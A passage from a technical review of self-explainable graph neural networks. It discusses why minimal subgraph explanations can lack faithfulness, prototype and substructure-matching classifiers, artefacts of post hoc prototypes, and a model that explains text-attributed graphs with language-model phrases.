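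Even a correct subgraph can fail such a test. Suppose a model classifies a molecule as mutagenic if it contains at least one NO₂ group, and a molecule has three. A minimal explanation shows one group, which is enough for the prediction, but removing that group does not change the prediction because two others remain. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that on some tasks, minimal explanations have no faithfulness, where faithfulness means including all and only the elements responsible for the prediction.

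*Enhancing Explainability of Graph Neural Networks Through Conceptual and Structural Analyses* (Bui, 2024) describes a method that classifies a new graph by comparing it with stored substructures that recur in the training graphs. The method finds the most similar substructures and adds up their scores for each class. To compare two structures, it matches their nodes to minimise the total difference between them, so a user can also see which atoms correspond. The method was more accurate than all the baselines in Bui's comparison.

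Fitting prototypes to a model after training brings back the problems of post hoc interpretation. *DGPExplainer* (2026), which extends prototypes to networks that change over time, warns that prototypes fitted this way may be artefacts of the extraction method.

Subgraphs can also be hard to read, especially for people who don't know the field. For graphs whose nodes have text, *Exploring Concept Subspace for Self-explainable Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces subgraphs with phrases. Its model compares the vector for a node and its surroundings with the vectors of phrases suggested by a language model, and predicts the class from these similarities alone. The model was about as accurate as ordinary graph networks. The phrases are easier to read than a subgraph, but the explanation no longer includes an actual case that a user could look up.
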